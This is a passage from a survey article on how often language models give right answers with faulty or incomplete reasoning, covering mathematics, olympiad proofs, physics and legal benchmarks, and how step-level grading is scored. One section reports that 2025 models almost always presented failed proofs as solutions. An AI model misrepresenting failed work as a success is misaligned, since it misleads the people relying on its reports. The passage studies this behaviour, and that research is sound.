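| 10 steps, one wrong | 0.90 | no | no | no |

The choice of threshold matters most for chains of three to five steps, a length common in school problems. If many of the flawed chains had four steps and one error, the rate would drop sharply at a threshold of 0.7. An average also ignores whether the answer depends on a given step. At a threshold of 0.8, a five-step chain with one wrong step passes even if the answer depends on that step, while a four-step chain fails because of a wrong step that the answer doesn't use.

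A model can reach the right answer through errors that cancel out. In Advani's example, a model calculating 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then writes the result as 12, the right answer, even though 0.2 times 80 is 16. But the "50–69%" figure is the share of right answers that three language models scored below 0.8, so it does not mean that more than half of the right answers came about by luck.

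### Olympiad proofs

In early 2025 the best models rivaled top human competitors in contests that check only a final number. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) then gave eleven models four attempts at each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Four graders with olympiad experience marked the solutions, with two independently scoring each one out of seven. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven models scored below 5% and together produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts.

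One problem shows why the marks were so low. The task is to find every positive whole number k that makes a certain expression a whole number for all positive whole n. When n is 2, the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. Trying a few more small cases suggests, correctly, that every even k works. A contest that checks only answers would give full marks for that answer. The olympiad also requires a proof that every even k works for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on the problem.

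The graders often saw models assert that a pattern from small cases held in general, or call a crucial step trivial. Petrov and colleagues link some of this behavior to training that rewards a boxed final answer. On this same problem, the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers work, but its later reasoning became confused and it boxed only the number 2. A score based only on the final answer would have marked it wrong despite the correct deduction.

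Olympiad marks don't directly measure faulty reasoning behind right answers, because the problems were harder than those in the answer-only contests and many attempts made no progress. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues took problems from answer-only contests, kept only solutions with the right final answer, and had experienced competitors judge whether each argument was a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about 8% of its accuracy when a valid proof was also required. OpenAI's o3 had similar accuracy on final answers but lost almost 30%. Depending on how the published figures are read, somewhere between 30% and 40% of o3's right answers came with faulty reasoning.

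When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge errs about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so the true losses may be somewhat larger.

Results have improved quickly since then. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) was among the first developers to have the olympiad officially grade its model's solutions. An early version of *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA olympiad, up from a best score of 30% a year earlier. Models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got the first perfect AI scores at the international contest in July 2026, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said the organizers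 had graded its model's solutions. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

Models have also become more likely to report when they fail to solve a problem. The 2025 models almost always presented their failed olympiad attempts as solutions. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions acknowledged the failure, and o3 wrote 109 of those. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tests this by asking models to prove conjectures that recent papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader doesn't need to check the mathematics. On the August 2026 set, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. On a companion set of questions with definite answers, it labeled all its wrong answers as guesses.

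### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a step only if the step follows from axioms, definitions or results already checked. A proof fails if it has a false premise, a missing premise or an invalid inference, or if it uses a theorem where the theorem's conditions don't hold. By late 2026, leading models were producing proofs of major open problems that Lean accepts.

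Outcome scores and process scores agree for such a proof, because the proof is the answer and the computer has verified every step. In the formula for lucky answers given earlier, g (the probability that a faulty chain is marked right anyway) becomes zero, and so does the faulty share of right answers, however many faulty attempts the model made along the way. The gap between the two scores therefore depends on what the task demands and how strictly a person or program checks the result, and is not a fixed property of language models.

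According to *The Open Proof Corpus*, the best openly available model for writing formal proofs in 2025 solved fewer than 19% of the problems in PutnamBench, a set drawn from an undergraduate competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, proved almost 83% of the problems that the judges examined.

Even when a proof passes Lean's check, people still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to ask about. The check also doesn't cover any English explanation the model gives with the proof. Most questions in medicine have no formal version to check, because a diagnosis depends on physical facts, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumor.

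### Frontier models in physics

The most informative count from 2026 concerns physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark. The researchers used only questions with an exact answer, to make guessing difficult, and asked the models for numbered steps. Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated all 237. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

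The models gave 154 right answers, and 24 of these (15.6%) contained a false step. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 by how the error affected the solution. In eight, the model made the error while exploring an idea or corrected it before the conclusion. Excluding these lowers the rate to 10.4%. Seven more errors were in side remarks, and excluding them as well lowers the rate to 5.8%. Another seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't affect the answer requested. In the remaining two solutions (1.3%), the argument for the right answer failed.

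One of the two questions asked how a mute on the bridge of a violin changes certain quantities, including whether the last of them, the resonance frequency, goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the resonance frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many of a set of computed values lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of them were identical, but its count was still right because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, lie below 14.

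Two lucky answers alongside 83 wrong ones is roughly what one would expect when right answers are hard to reach by accident. The numbers are too small to support a stronger conclusion, and the labels are uncertain. The physicists and the language models agreed in 79.3% of cases on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to decide 16 of the 24 labels. The labelers also knew the right answer, which may have made them less likely to notice subtle errors in solutions that reached it.

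Benchmarks also contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six benchmarks it audited. Faults in the benchmarks explained 63% of the supposed model errors that its experts examined. In many of those cases, the model's solution was correct and the reference was wrong. A model that reproduces a wrong reference answer gets full marks on an uncorrected benchmark.

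Expert reading is expensive, but *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking olympiad-level proofs still relies mainly on it. Some researchers use a panel of models instead. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel read solutions to the 2026 AIME by an open model called nemotron-3-super. It found an average of 0.99 defects in solutions with right answers, 0.17 of them fatal, and 4.86 in solutions with wrong answers, 2.31 of them fatal. An average of 0.17 means that at most 17% of the right answers had a fatal defect, and fewer if some had several.

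### Better models or looser definitions?

| Study | Models | Graders | What counted as a fault | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Ten versions of a 2022 model | Two human raters | One major mistake | 3.4–19.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V | One physician per question | A flaw in any of three parts | 35.5% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues, *The Open Proof Corpus* | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | One or two expert judges | No valid proof | About 8% and 30–40% |
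| Advani | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters | Three LLM judges | Average step mark below 0.8 | 50–69% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models of 2026 | Physicists, two LLMs and the lead author | Any false step | 15.6% |
| The same | The same | The same | The argument fails | 1.3% |

Models are easiest to compare within a single study, because the graders and the definition stay the same. On the same contest problems, o3's share of right answers with faulty reasoning was several times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the model versions that Uesato and colleagues tested, the rate varied almost sixfold depending on training. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower rate, since o3 and Gemini were about equally accurate.

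In the physics study, changing the definition alters the rate twelvefold for the same solutions. The rate also depends on how many raters must agree. For the version with the highest rate in the school mathematics study, it was 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

Two studies that used GSM8K can be roughly compared. Uesato and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind 3.4% to 19.8% of right answers, and Advani found it behind 44% to 63%. Advani's models are much smaller but also newer. The 0.8 threshold can't explain the higher rates, because it passes a long chain with one wrong step, which the earlier rule would fail. Half marks for partly flawed steps and the use of language models as judges may explain some of the difference. Nobody has graded the same chains both ways, so how much of the difference is due to the models is unknown.

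Studies also differ in how they count omissions. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible but unsupported claim as an error, while Wang and colleagues counted any leap over an essential step. Some of the physics solutions might therefore fail as proofs. Even in mathematics, however, graders allow some flaws. In a 2026 test of research-level problems, described in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, expert graders accepted proofs with minor, easily patched flaws, as journals do, and some answers were borderline. The 40% of incomplete warrants that Zhao and colleagues found in decisions under written rules consists largely of omissions, so it is closer to the physicians' verdicts on completeness than to a rate of false steps.

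## Right legal answers on false, inapplicable or missing grounds

In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) examined how five models from 2023 and 2024 answered 175 multiple-choice questions on American civil procedure, the rules that govern how lawsuits run. The models' error rates are now out of date, but the study is still useful because it classifies errors in the steps of legal reasoning and because people checked some of its automatic grader's findings.

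### Civil procedure, step by step

The questions come from a study guide for law students. Each one opens with a passage explaining the relevant rules and precedents, then describes a dispute and offers several answers. The guide also explains which answer is right and why. Because the passage supplies the law, a model doesn't have to remember it, and most mistakes come from misreading or misapplying the rules provided.

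Four students read 120 reasoning chains that four of the models had written for the same 30 questions. They spent 30 to 60 minutes comparing each chain with the guide's explanation. Mishra and colleagues built their classification from the errors the students found. They call every step before the final answer a premise.

| Level | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Misinterpretation | The model misreads, misapplies or leaves out part of the law, the facts or the question |
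| Premise | Irrelevant premise | The step may be true, but the argument doesn't need it |
| Premise | Factual hallucination | The step contradicts the facts given or invents new ones |
| Conclusion | Wrong, from false premises | An error in a premise leads to the wrong option |
| Conclusion | Wrong, from incomplete premises | The premises are true but do not support the option chosen |
| Conclusion | Right, from false premises | The model picks the right option despite an error in a premise |
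| Conclusion | Right, from incomplete premises | The model picks the right option without enough support |
| Conclusion | Right, with hallucinated content | The model picks the right letter but misstates what the option says |

The classification links misinterpretations and irrelevant premises to errors of law, and factual hallucinations to errors of fact. Misinterpretation is a broad label that can cover a false, inapplicable or missing premise. The students used it for 115 of the 131 premise errors they labeled, so it's unclear from the counts which of those three faults was most common.

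One chain of reasoning reaches the right answer but contains both a harmless mistake and a serious one. Castor Chemical, a California company, sues Pollux, also from California, in state court for breaking a contract to make a drug. Pollux replies that federal patent law prevented him from making it and moves the case to federal court. A defendant can do this only if the plaintiff could have filed the case there. Castor couldn't have, because its claim rests on state contract law, and a federal defense doesn't change that.

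The model correctly chose the option saying that Pollux could not move the case to federal court. It described the dispute as one between two companies when Pollux is a person, but this mistake does not affect the answer. It also reasoned that the case had to stay in state court because Castor had brought it there. Every case that a defendant moves to federal court starts in state court, so this reasoning would prevent defendants from ever moving a case.

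Mishra and colleagues score each chain in two ways besides accuracy:

soundness = premises without an error / all premises

correctness = 1 if every premise and the final answer are right, otherwise 0

Two of the four premises in the chain about Castor contain errors, so the chain has a soundness of 0.5 and a correctness of 0, although it gets full marks when only the outcome is scored. The correctness score doesn't distinguish between the slip about Pollux and the mistake about federal courts, since either alone would reduce it to 0.

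GPT-4o graded all 875 chains because reading them by hand would have taken hundreds of hours. It checked the premises for each kind of error using a separate prompt, with the guide's explanation available for comparison. It then merged its findings and checked the chosen option. The next table gives the average scores. Its last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show how many right answers came with at least one error.

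| Model | Soundness | Accuracy | Correctness | Right answers with an error, GPT-4o as grader (175 questions) | Right answers with an error, students as graders (30 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.623 | 0.371 | 0.131 | 65% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.493 | 0.451 | 0.137 | 70% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.607 | 0.417 | 0.217 | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.417 | 42% | 17% |
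| GPT-4o | 0.784 | 0.737 | 0.445 | 40% | not graded |

GPT-4o gave about 129 right answers (accuracy 0.737), and about 78 of its chains were right throughout (correctness 0.445). The other 51 or so right answers, 40% of the 129, had a flagged error in the chain. Most of these errors were in premises, but in some cases the model had only misstated the option it chose.

Errors tended to cluster in the same chains. GPT-4o wrote an average of 5.56 premises per chain, and 78.4% of its premises were sound. If errors were independent, about 26% of chains (0.784^5.56) would have no errors. The actual share was at least 44.5%. The grader flagged roughly 210 of the model's 974 premises, in at most 97 chains, so chains with any flagged premise had more than two on average.

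One likely cause is that later steps build on earlier ones, so one mistake can lead to others. Hard questions would have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues also observe that much of a typical chain repeats the passage, and that most errors occur in the few steps that draw new inferences. A chain can therefore get a high soundness score largely by copying the passage.

### Whether the flagged errors were real

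The students found far fewer faults behind right answers than GPT-4o did. Their grades give GPT-4-turbo an accuracy of 0.60 and a correctness of 0.50, meaning that 18 of its 30 answers were right and 15 of those had no errors in their reasoning. A separate tally of the students' labels differs slightly, with one faulty chain among 17 right answers. By the students' labels, then, between 6% and 17% of GPT-4-turbo's right answers had faulty reasoning. GPT-4o graded the same model on all 175 questions and gave it an accuracy of 0.725 and a correctness of 0.417, which puts that share at 42%.

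Some of this difference could come from the choice of questions, and some from GPT-4o flagging sound reasoning. GPT-4o also graded the same 30 chains, and it flagged four of the 16 in which the students found no errors. If it flagged a quarter of all error-free chains and caught every faulty one, it would flag about 38% of the right answers when only 17% had errors. False alarms could therefore explain most of the gap, although 16 chains are too few to estimate their rate well.

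The 40% figure for GPT-4o is the least certain, because GPT-4o graded its own chains and the students graded none of them. The choice of grader can also change the result drastically. When Mishra and colleagues used Gemini-1.5-Flash instead of GPT-4o to grade Mistral's chains, it passed only about 21% of the steps that the students had found no errors in.

With four options per question, the formula for lucky answers predicts about 15 of them alongside GPT-4o's 46 wrong answers, far fewer than the 51 right answers with flagged errors. Many of the 51 must have been flagged wrongly or contain mistakes that didn't decide the answer, unless the model's faulty reasoning was much better than chance at finding the right option.

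Mishra and colleagues instead take the gap between accuracy and correctness to suggest that models often rely on superficial patterns from their training rather than genuine reasoning. That may be true, but these scores can't establish it, because a model that reasons well and makes one slip gets the same correctness score as a model that recognizes the question and invents reasons for the answer.

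### Where Marla lives

One of the questions shows how debatable a flagged error can be. It asks for the domicile of a woman named Marla, meaning the state that the law treats as her home. Marla grew up in Montana and moves to Denver for a two-year program in hair styling, though she isn't sure she wants to be a stylist. If she likes the program, she will finish it and look for work in Denver or elsewhere in the West, perhaps in Montana. If not, she will leave and look for a job, preferably in Denver. She rents an apartment for six months.

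Under the rule in the passage, a person's domicile is the last state where they lived with the intention of staying indefinitely. "Indefinitely" means that the person has no plan to leave at a definite time or after a definite event, even if they don't intend to stay forever. The right answer is Colorado, because Marla's plans are open-ended.

One model chose Colorado after writing that Marla's intent was "somewhat ambiguous" and listing her possible plans. GPT-4o flagged this as a misinterpretation, on the ground that her plans were open-ended rather than ambiguous. The distinction has some legal basis, since the rule depends on whether she has a definite plan to leave, not on how clear her wishes are. But the step describes the facts fairly, and many lawyers would probably accept the word "ambiguous". Mishra and colleagues also write of Marla's "ambiguous plans" when they introduce the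 example.

The grader had a better reason to object to Mistral's chain. Mistral's answer was also Colorado, but one of its steps was that Marla's intent to stay for the duration of her program could make Colorado her domicile. A program ends, so intending to stay until then is not intending to stay indefinitely. In the passage's example, Acari keeps his Hawaiian domicile when he leaves for a one-year acting job in California, but Mistral's reasoning would move his domicile to California.

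Even when the grader found a real error, its label could vary with the prompt. It labeled Mistral's step a "misinterpretation" under one prompt and a "factual hallucination" under another, and the final summary kept only "misinterpretation". Both chains about Marla scored 0 for correctness, whether the problem was a questionable adjective or a misuse of the legal test.

True but unnecessary steps also reduce the correctness score to 0. One question is about how much money must be at stake before a federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states. One model's response included the true statement that the Constitution sets no minimum, which the students marked as irrelevant because the question concerned the minimum set by Congress. The model's final answer was wrong for a different reason: it was exactly $75,000, and the law requires more than that. Even if the answer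 had been right, the irrelevant statement would have reduced the score to 0. Such cases seem to have been uncommon, since only eight of the students' 131 labels were for irrelevant premises.

### Specifying the grounds in advance

A grader who looks for errors needs some idea of what a sound argument would contain. For each case in RGDT-Bench, Zhao and colleagues write a "reference warrant" before grading. The warrant, which the models never see, specifies the judgments a response must make, the rules and evidence that support them, and how they combine into a decision.

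The benchmark has four kinds of task. Policy tasks are questions about official rules, such as whether a buyer can reclaim value-added tax on a computer for private use. Contract tasks are about whether a contract's text supports a set of conditions. Regulation tasks involve applying administrative rules to a person's situation. Transaction tasks are about whether a team's proposed deal complies with the collective bargaining agreement of the NBA, the American professional basketball league.

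Zhao and colleagues prepared 452 cases and presented some of them in more than one form, for a total of 904 prompts. Six models answered each prompt 16 times, which produced 86,784 responses. Each response has a reasoning chain and a separate final decision.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, first extracts the claims from each reasoning chain. It receives the task and a neutral list of the conditions, but not the reference warrant or the separate final decision, and is instructed not to fill gaps or correct mistakes. An ordinary computer program then runs five checks comparing the extracted claims and the final decision with the reference warrant.

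For example, Pat is 83, and a rule exempts people over 75 from a fee. A complete response says that Pat is 83, that the exemption therefore applies, and that Pat doesn't have to pay. The failures in the table are hypothetical.

| Check | What the response must do | How a response about Pat could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Base each judgment on the rules that govern it | It calls Pat exempt without using the age rule |
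| Condition | State every required judgment, and get it right | It never considers whether Pat is over 75 |
| Evidence | Support each judgment with the material supplied | It infers Pat's age from an unrelated fact |
| Aggregation | Combine all the required judgments as the rules prescribe | It finds that Pat meets the age condition but never connects this to the fee |
| Outcome | Give the right final decision | It decides that Pat must pay |

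Some cases have more than one acceptable reference warrant. Let R be 1 if a response passes a given check against a given reference warrant, and 0 if it fails. The completeness score W is then

W = 1 if at least one reference warrant gives R = 1 on all five checks, otherwise W = 0.

A response can't pass some checks against one reference and the rest against another. The "correct-answer warrant gap" is the share of right answers with incomplete warrants:

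gap = right answers with W = 0 / right answers that the program could evaluate.

Extraction failed in about 0.4% of cases on average, and the program couldn't evaluate those responses. If extraction worked but the response omitted a required claim, it counted as incomplete.

To pass the checks in the Transaction tasks, a response needs an acceptable rule, but it can also cite rules that don't apply and still count as complete. Zhao and colleagues record a mismatch between the rules used and the reference rules separately, without changing the completeness label.

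### How many right answers had incomplete warrants

The published rates use only the test set, which has 17,280 of the 86,784 responses and covers 90 cases. All six models have publicly available weights, and the table lists them by family and size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Accuracy | Complete warrants, all responses | Gap | Gap without the aggregation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
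| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss, 120B | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Average | 69.4% | 45.2% | 40.2% | 35.7% |

The two DeepSeek models raise the mean gap considerably. Without them, it is about 29%, or 23.5% if the aggregation check is also left out. The larger model in each family had the smaller gap, but the difference between the two Qwen models was only 0.6 points.

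The smaller DeepSeek model's accuracy of 43.9% is not far above chance, because most of the questions have two or three possible answers. If a faulty chain reaches the right answer 40% of the time, the formula for lucky answers predicts that about 85% of this model's right answers were lucky, compared with 9% for the larger Qwen model. The measured gaps were 76.7% and 24.8%. Luck could explain the DeepSeek model's whole gap, but many of the Qwen model's incomplete warrants probably come from omissions or from mistakes that didn't affect the decision.

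The benchmark also varies how much irrelevant material surrounds the required rules and evidence. In some versions of the Contract and Transaction tasks, Zhao and colleagues added passages that looked relevant but didn't settle the question. Completeness barely changed, rising by one percentage point on average. When the models were instead given longer stretches of the original documents, completeness fell by 6.7 points on average and in 11 of 12 comparisons. The longer versions also changed where the relevant passages appeared and how much other text lay between them, so length may not be the only cause.

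The next table covers responses that reached the right answer with incomplete warrants and shows which checks they failed. It omits the outcome check because they all passed it.

| Check | Failed this check | Failed only this check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule use | 44.5% | 31.8% |
| Condition | 32.3% | 2.8% |
| Evidence | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Aggregation | 41.6% | 9.5% |

The figures in the middle column add up to more than 100% because 35.9% of the responses failed at least two checks. Responses failed the rule-use check most often. A response fails that check if it names no rule for a judgment or relies on the wrong one, so the figure combines missing and inapplicable premises.

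The condition check comes closest to measuring false premises. Among the 4,187 right answers with incomplete warrants, 1,237 contained a wrong judgment about a condition and 391 omitted a required condition. At the average accuracy of 69.4%, the test set has about 12,000 right answers, so roughly one in ten included a wrong judgment about a condition. This is an estimate because the published accuracy weights the eight combinations of task and version equally, although they contain different numbers of cases.

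A wrong judgment may still have no effect on the decision. In one Regulation case, an applicant qualifies only if a relative in the armed forces received treatment and would probably have been discharged because of a disability. The applicant's father served in the army and lost a leg, but the file has no information about treatment or discharge. The model wrote, "He lost a leg, likely discharged." It then correctly decided that the evidence was insufficient. The missing information about treatment was enough to justify that decision. If the file had recorded treatment, the same assumption about discharge could have led the model to approve the application without adequate evidence.

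Such assumptions sometimes lead to wrong answers. In a Transaction case, the file gave the total salary of one basketball team but not the other's. A model assumed that the other team was below the league's salary limit and wrongly approved the deal. Scoring only the final answer would detect this mistake but not the similar one about the soldier.

### Why an incomplete warrant can be a good argument

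The gap's main limit is that it counts some valid arguments as incomplete. Zhao and colleagues show this with a Contract case that has three conditions, about returning, copying and retaining confidential information. The instructions say to answer "negative" if the contract contradicts at least one. A model correctly found that the contract supported the condition about returning information, left the one about copying unresolved, and contradicted the one about retaining it. The model used the right rules and evidence for all three, and correctly answered "negative" because of the contradiction.

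The response contained nothing false and its argument was sufficient, but it still failed the aggregation check because its final step mentioned only the contradicted condition. The 40.2% is therefore not a rate of wrong reasoning.

Leaving out the aggregation check lowers the average to 35.7%, but that isn't a rate of wrong reasoning either, because a response can still fail for stopping after it found a decisive condition or for making a correct judgment without connecting it to a rule. Few responses left out a condition, though, which suggests that stopping early was not the main cause.

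To test whether the models were simply being brief, Zhao and colleagues told them to assess every condition and applicable rule, including conditions that could no longer change the decision. In one version the models wrote ordinary prose, and in the other they filled in a set of headings. The average gap fell from 40.08% to 38.09% with prose and to 38.81% with headings. In each version, five of the six models improved slightly, while the larger DeepSeek model got about two points worse.

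A change of one or two points suggests that harmless brevity doesn't explain most of the gap. Some models may have been unable to identify everything they needed to cover, and others may have ignored the new instructions. The original prompt had already asked them to cite any rule or evidence they relied on, so the new instructions added less for the rule and evidence checks than for the others.

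Another limit is that the program checks text that resembles working notes more than an explanation for the person affected, because the models wrote their reasoning in a channel separate from the final answer, which contained only the decision. A model with incomplete notes might still write a complete justification if asked for one afterward, but the experiment didn't test this.

Three legal professionals reviewed 720 of the responses, and their majority verdict agreed with the automatic label in 87.1% of cases (kappa 0.739). Replacing the automatic labels with theirs changed the gap by less than two percentage points on each kind of task. This is good evidence that the program applies its definition consistently, but the reviewers worked from the same reference warrants and requirements, so their agreement doesn't show that the definition matches what a lawyer would normally call a flawed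 argument.

### What the two studies support together

The 40% for GPT-4o in civil procedure is the share of right answers in which an automatic grader found an error. The 40.2% in RGDT-Bench is the share of right answers that lacked a required ground, averaged over six very different models. The two figures are similar by coincidence, and neither estimates how often models reach right legal answers by luck.

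Together, the studies support the weaker claim that many right answers to questions about rules come with reasons that someone would have to correct or complete before using them as a full justification. The stronger models in each study generally gave reasons that needed less of this work, but even the best model in RGDT-Bench gave incomplete warrants for about a quarter of its right answers. The share of right answers whose reasons contain a mistake, rather than a gap, is probably much smaller for capable models. The students' grades suggest 6% to 17% for GPT-4-turbo, though from fewer than 20 right answers, and the rough estimate for wrong judgments about conditions in RGDT-Bench is 10% across all six models.

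Both studies also suggest that models have more trouble with rules than with the basic facts of a case. The students labeled only eight premises as factual hallucinations, and the most common failure in RGDT-Bench was in using rules. This may partly be because the tests give models a short, complete account of the facts. Real case files can be long and contradictory, and clients rarely supply the governing rules with their questions.

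Better prompts seem to offer only limited help. When Mishra and colleagues added descriptions of common errors to several kinds of prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by about two to four points. Gemini-1.5-Flash's accuracy rose with two kinds of prompt and fell with two others. They measured only accuracy in this experiment, so the effect on the premises is unknown.

These studies did not grade answers from any of the strongest models of late 2026. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tests a more recent model, GPT 5.4, on 30 European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. The model receives the facts and the alleged violations and has to reason about how the court would rule. People and language models then assess the quality of its reasoning.

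## Turning judgements of steps into a score

A grader who finds a faulty step must decide how much to lower the score of the whole chain. Mishra and colleagues scored reasoning about civil procedure in two ways. Their soundness score falls in proportion to the number of faulty premises, while their correctness score drops to zero at the first error. Both scores also depend on how the grader divides the reasoning into steps and what the grader counts as a fault.

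### Cutting a chain into steps

The easiest way to split a solution into steps is to cut wherever the model left a blank line. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this gives uneven steps when they built *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of mathematical solutions. Some solutions had a blank line after nearly every sentence, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. The researchers removed the breaks and had a language model insert new ones where each logical step ended. This second model altered the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers discarded any solution whose final answer changed.

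Steps of uneven size distort any score that counts steps. Suppose a response about Maria's insurance claim says that she reported the leak after 45 days, that the insurer never waived the 30-day deadline, and that her claim is therefore late. If this counts as one step, the whole step is wrong, but if it is split into three, a grader might accept two of them.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) divides proofs by argument instead. A language model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and reasoning, and records which modules rely on which. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as showing that all the nonzero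 numbers in the set had the same sign. The mismatch was easy to find once the two statements were side by side. Grading the original steps one at a time worked less well, whether or not the grader saw the rest of the solution.

Rewriting can also hide faults. If the model adds a premise that the original left out, the grader can't detect the omission. Barkallah and colleagues therefore compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences they find.

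### What to ask of each step

A grader can ask five different questions about a step, and a step can pass some and fail others.

| Question | A step in Maria's case that fails |
|---|---|
| Is it true? | The insurer never waived the deadline. |
| Do the file or earlier steps support it? | The leak began in March. (The file gives no date.) |
| Is it relevant? | Maria has made two claims before. |
| Is it new? | As already noted, Maria reported the leak after 45 days. |
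| Is it sufficient, with the earlier steps, for what it concludes? | The pipe leaked for months, so the insurer does not pay. (No step gives the rule on slow leaks.) |

Benchmarks differ in whether a step must be justified as well as correct. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) accepts a step in a proof only if it is correct and adequately justified, so a true claim that the model merely asserts gets no credit. The physicists working with Yeadon and colleagues were more lenient about unsupported claims.

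A reference solution makes all five questions easier to answer. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, and even they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. They received reference solutions but were told to check every step of the model's solution anyway. A grader with a reference solution may mark down a valid argument because it differs from the reference. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk in their benchmark of written rules by allowing more than one reference warrant for a case.

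### Combining the marks

Consider a five-step chain that reaches the right decision about Maria's claim:

1. The policy requires customers to report damage within 30 days of finding it.
2. Maria reported the leak after 45 days.
3. The insurer never waived the deadline.
4. Her claim is therefore too late.
5. The insurer can reject it.

Step 3 is false, and steps 4 and 5 depend on it. A grader who takes the earlier steps as given will mark the chain 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Pandit and colleagues also fail every step derived from a mistake, so they would mark it 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

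| Rule | Only step 3 marked wrong | Steps 3 to 5 marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the marks | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Minimum mark | 0 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Location of the first error | Step 3 | Step 3 |

The mean halves because of a convention about steps that come after an error. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of these steps debatable, since a valid deduction from a false premise is still on the wrong path. They therefore ask only for the first error, which avoids the dispute but ignores any separate mistake later in the chain.

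If every step is marked either 0 or 1, the minimum and all-or-nothing rules give the same score. They differ when marks can fall between 0 and 1. If the grader gives step 3 a mark of 0.2 and the others 0.9, the minimum rule gives 0.2, while an all-or-nothing rule that requires at least 0.5 on every step gives 0.

The next table shows the recalculated scores after changes to the chain, with each step marked on its own. The last column gives the share of the chain that comes before the first error.

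| Chain | Mean | Minimum or all-or-nothing | Share before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five steps | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Five true but useless steps added at the start | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 |
| The same five steps added at the end | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The same, with useless steps marked as faults | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A sound argument with a harmless false remark as step 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
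| The original, then a correction and a sound argument in three steps | 0.88 | 0 | 0.25 |

Padding a chain with useless steps raises its mean step score unless the grader penalizes them. Padding can't raise the minimum, but every extra step is another chance for the grader to lower it by mistake. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of good steps, and its errors are independent, a sound chain of five steps passes 86% of the time and a sound chain of 30 steps only 40%.

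None of these rules accounts for whether the conclusion depends on the faulty step. A record of which steps rely on which, like the one Barkallah and colleagues make, would show this. In their system, a language model also reviews all the objections at the end and can dismiss those about typos and harmless ambiguities. The user sets how strict this review is.

A self-correction needs similar treatment. Suppose the model adds that the insurer did waive the deadline, that the policy excludes slow leaks, and that the insurer can reject the claim for that reason. Someone who wants to reuse the argument needs only the steps that the final answer depends on, so a grader could drop the withdrawn steps and give the rest full marks. The response should have to state that the earlier step was wrong, and no later step should rely on it. If a chain includes both the claim that the insurer waived the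 deadline and the claim that it didn't, and withdraws neither, the grader should treat this as a contradiction rather than a correction. Withdrawn errors are still evidence of how the model works, and a benchmark can report them separately, as Yeadon and colleagues did in physics.

### Products and averages

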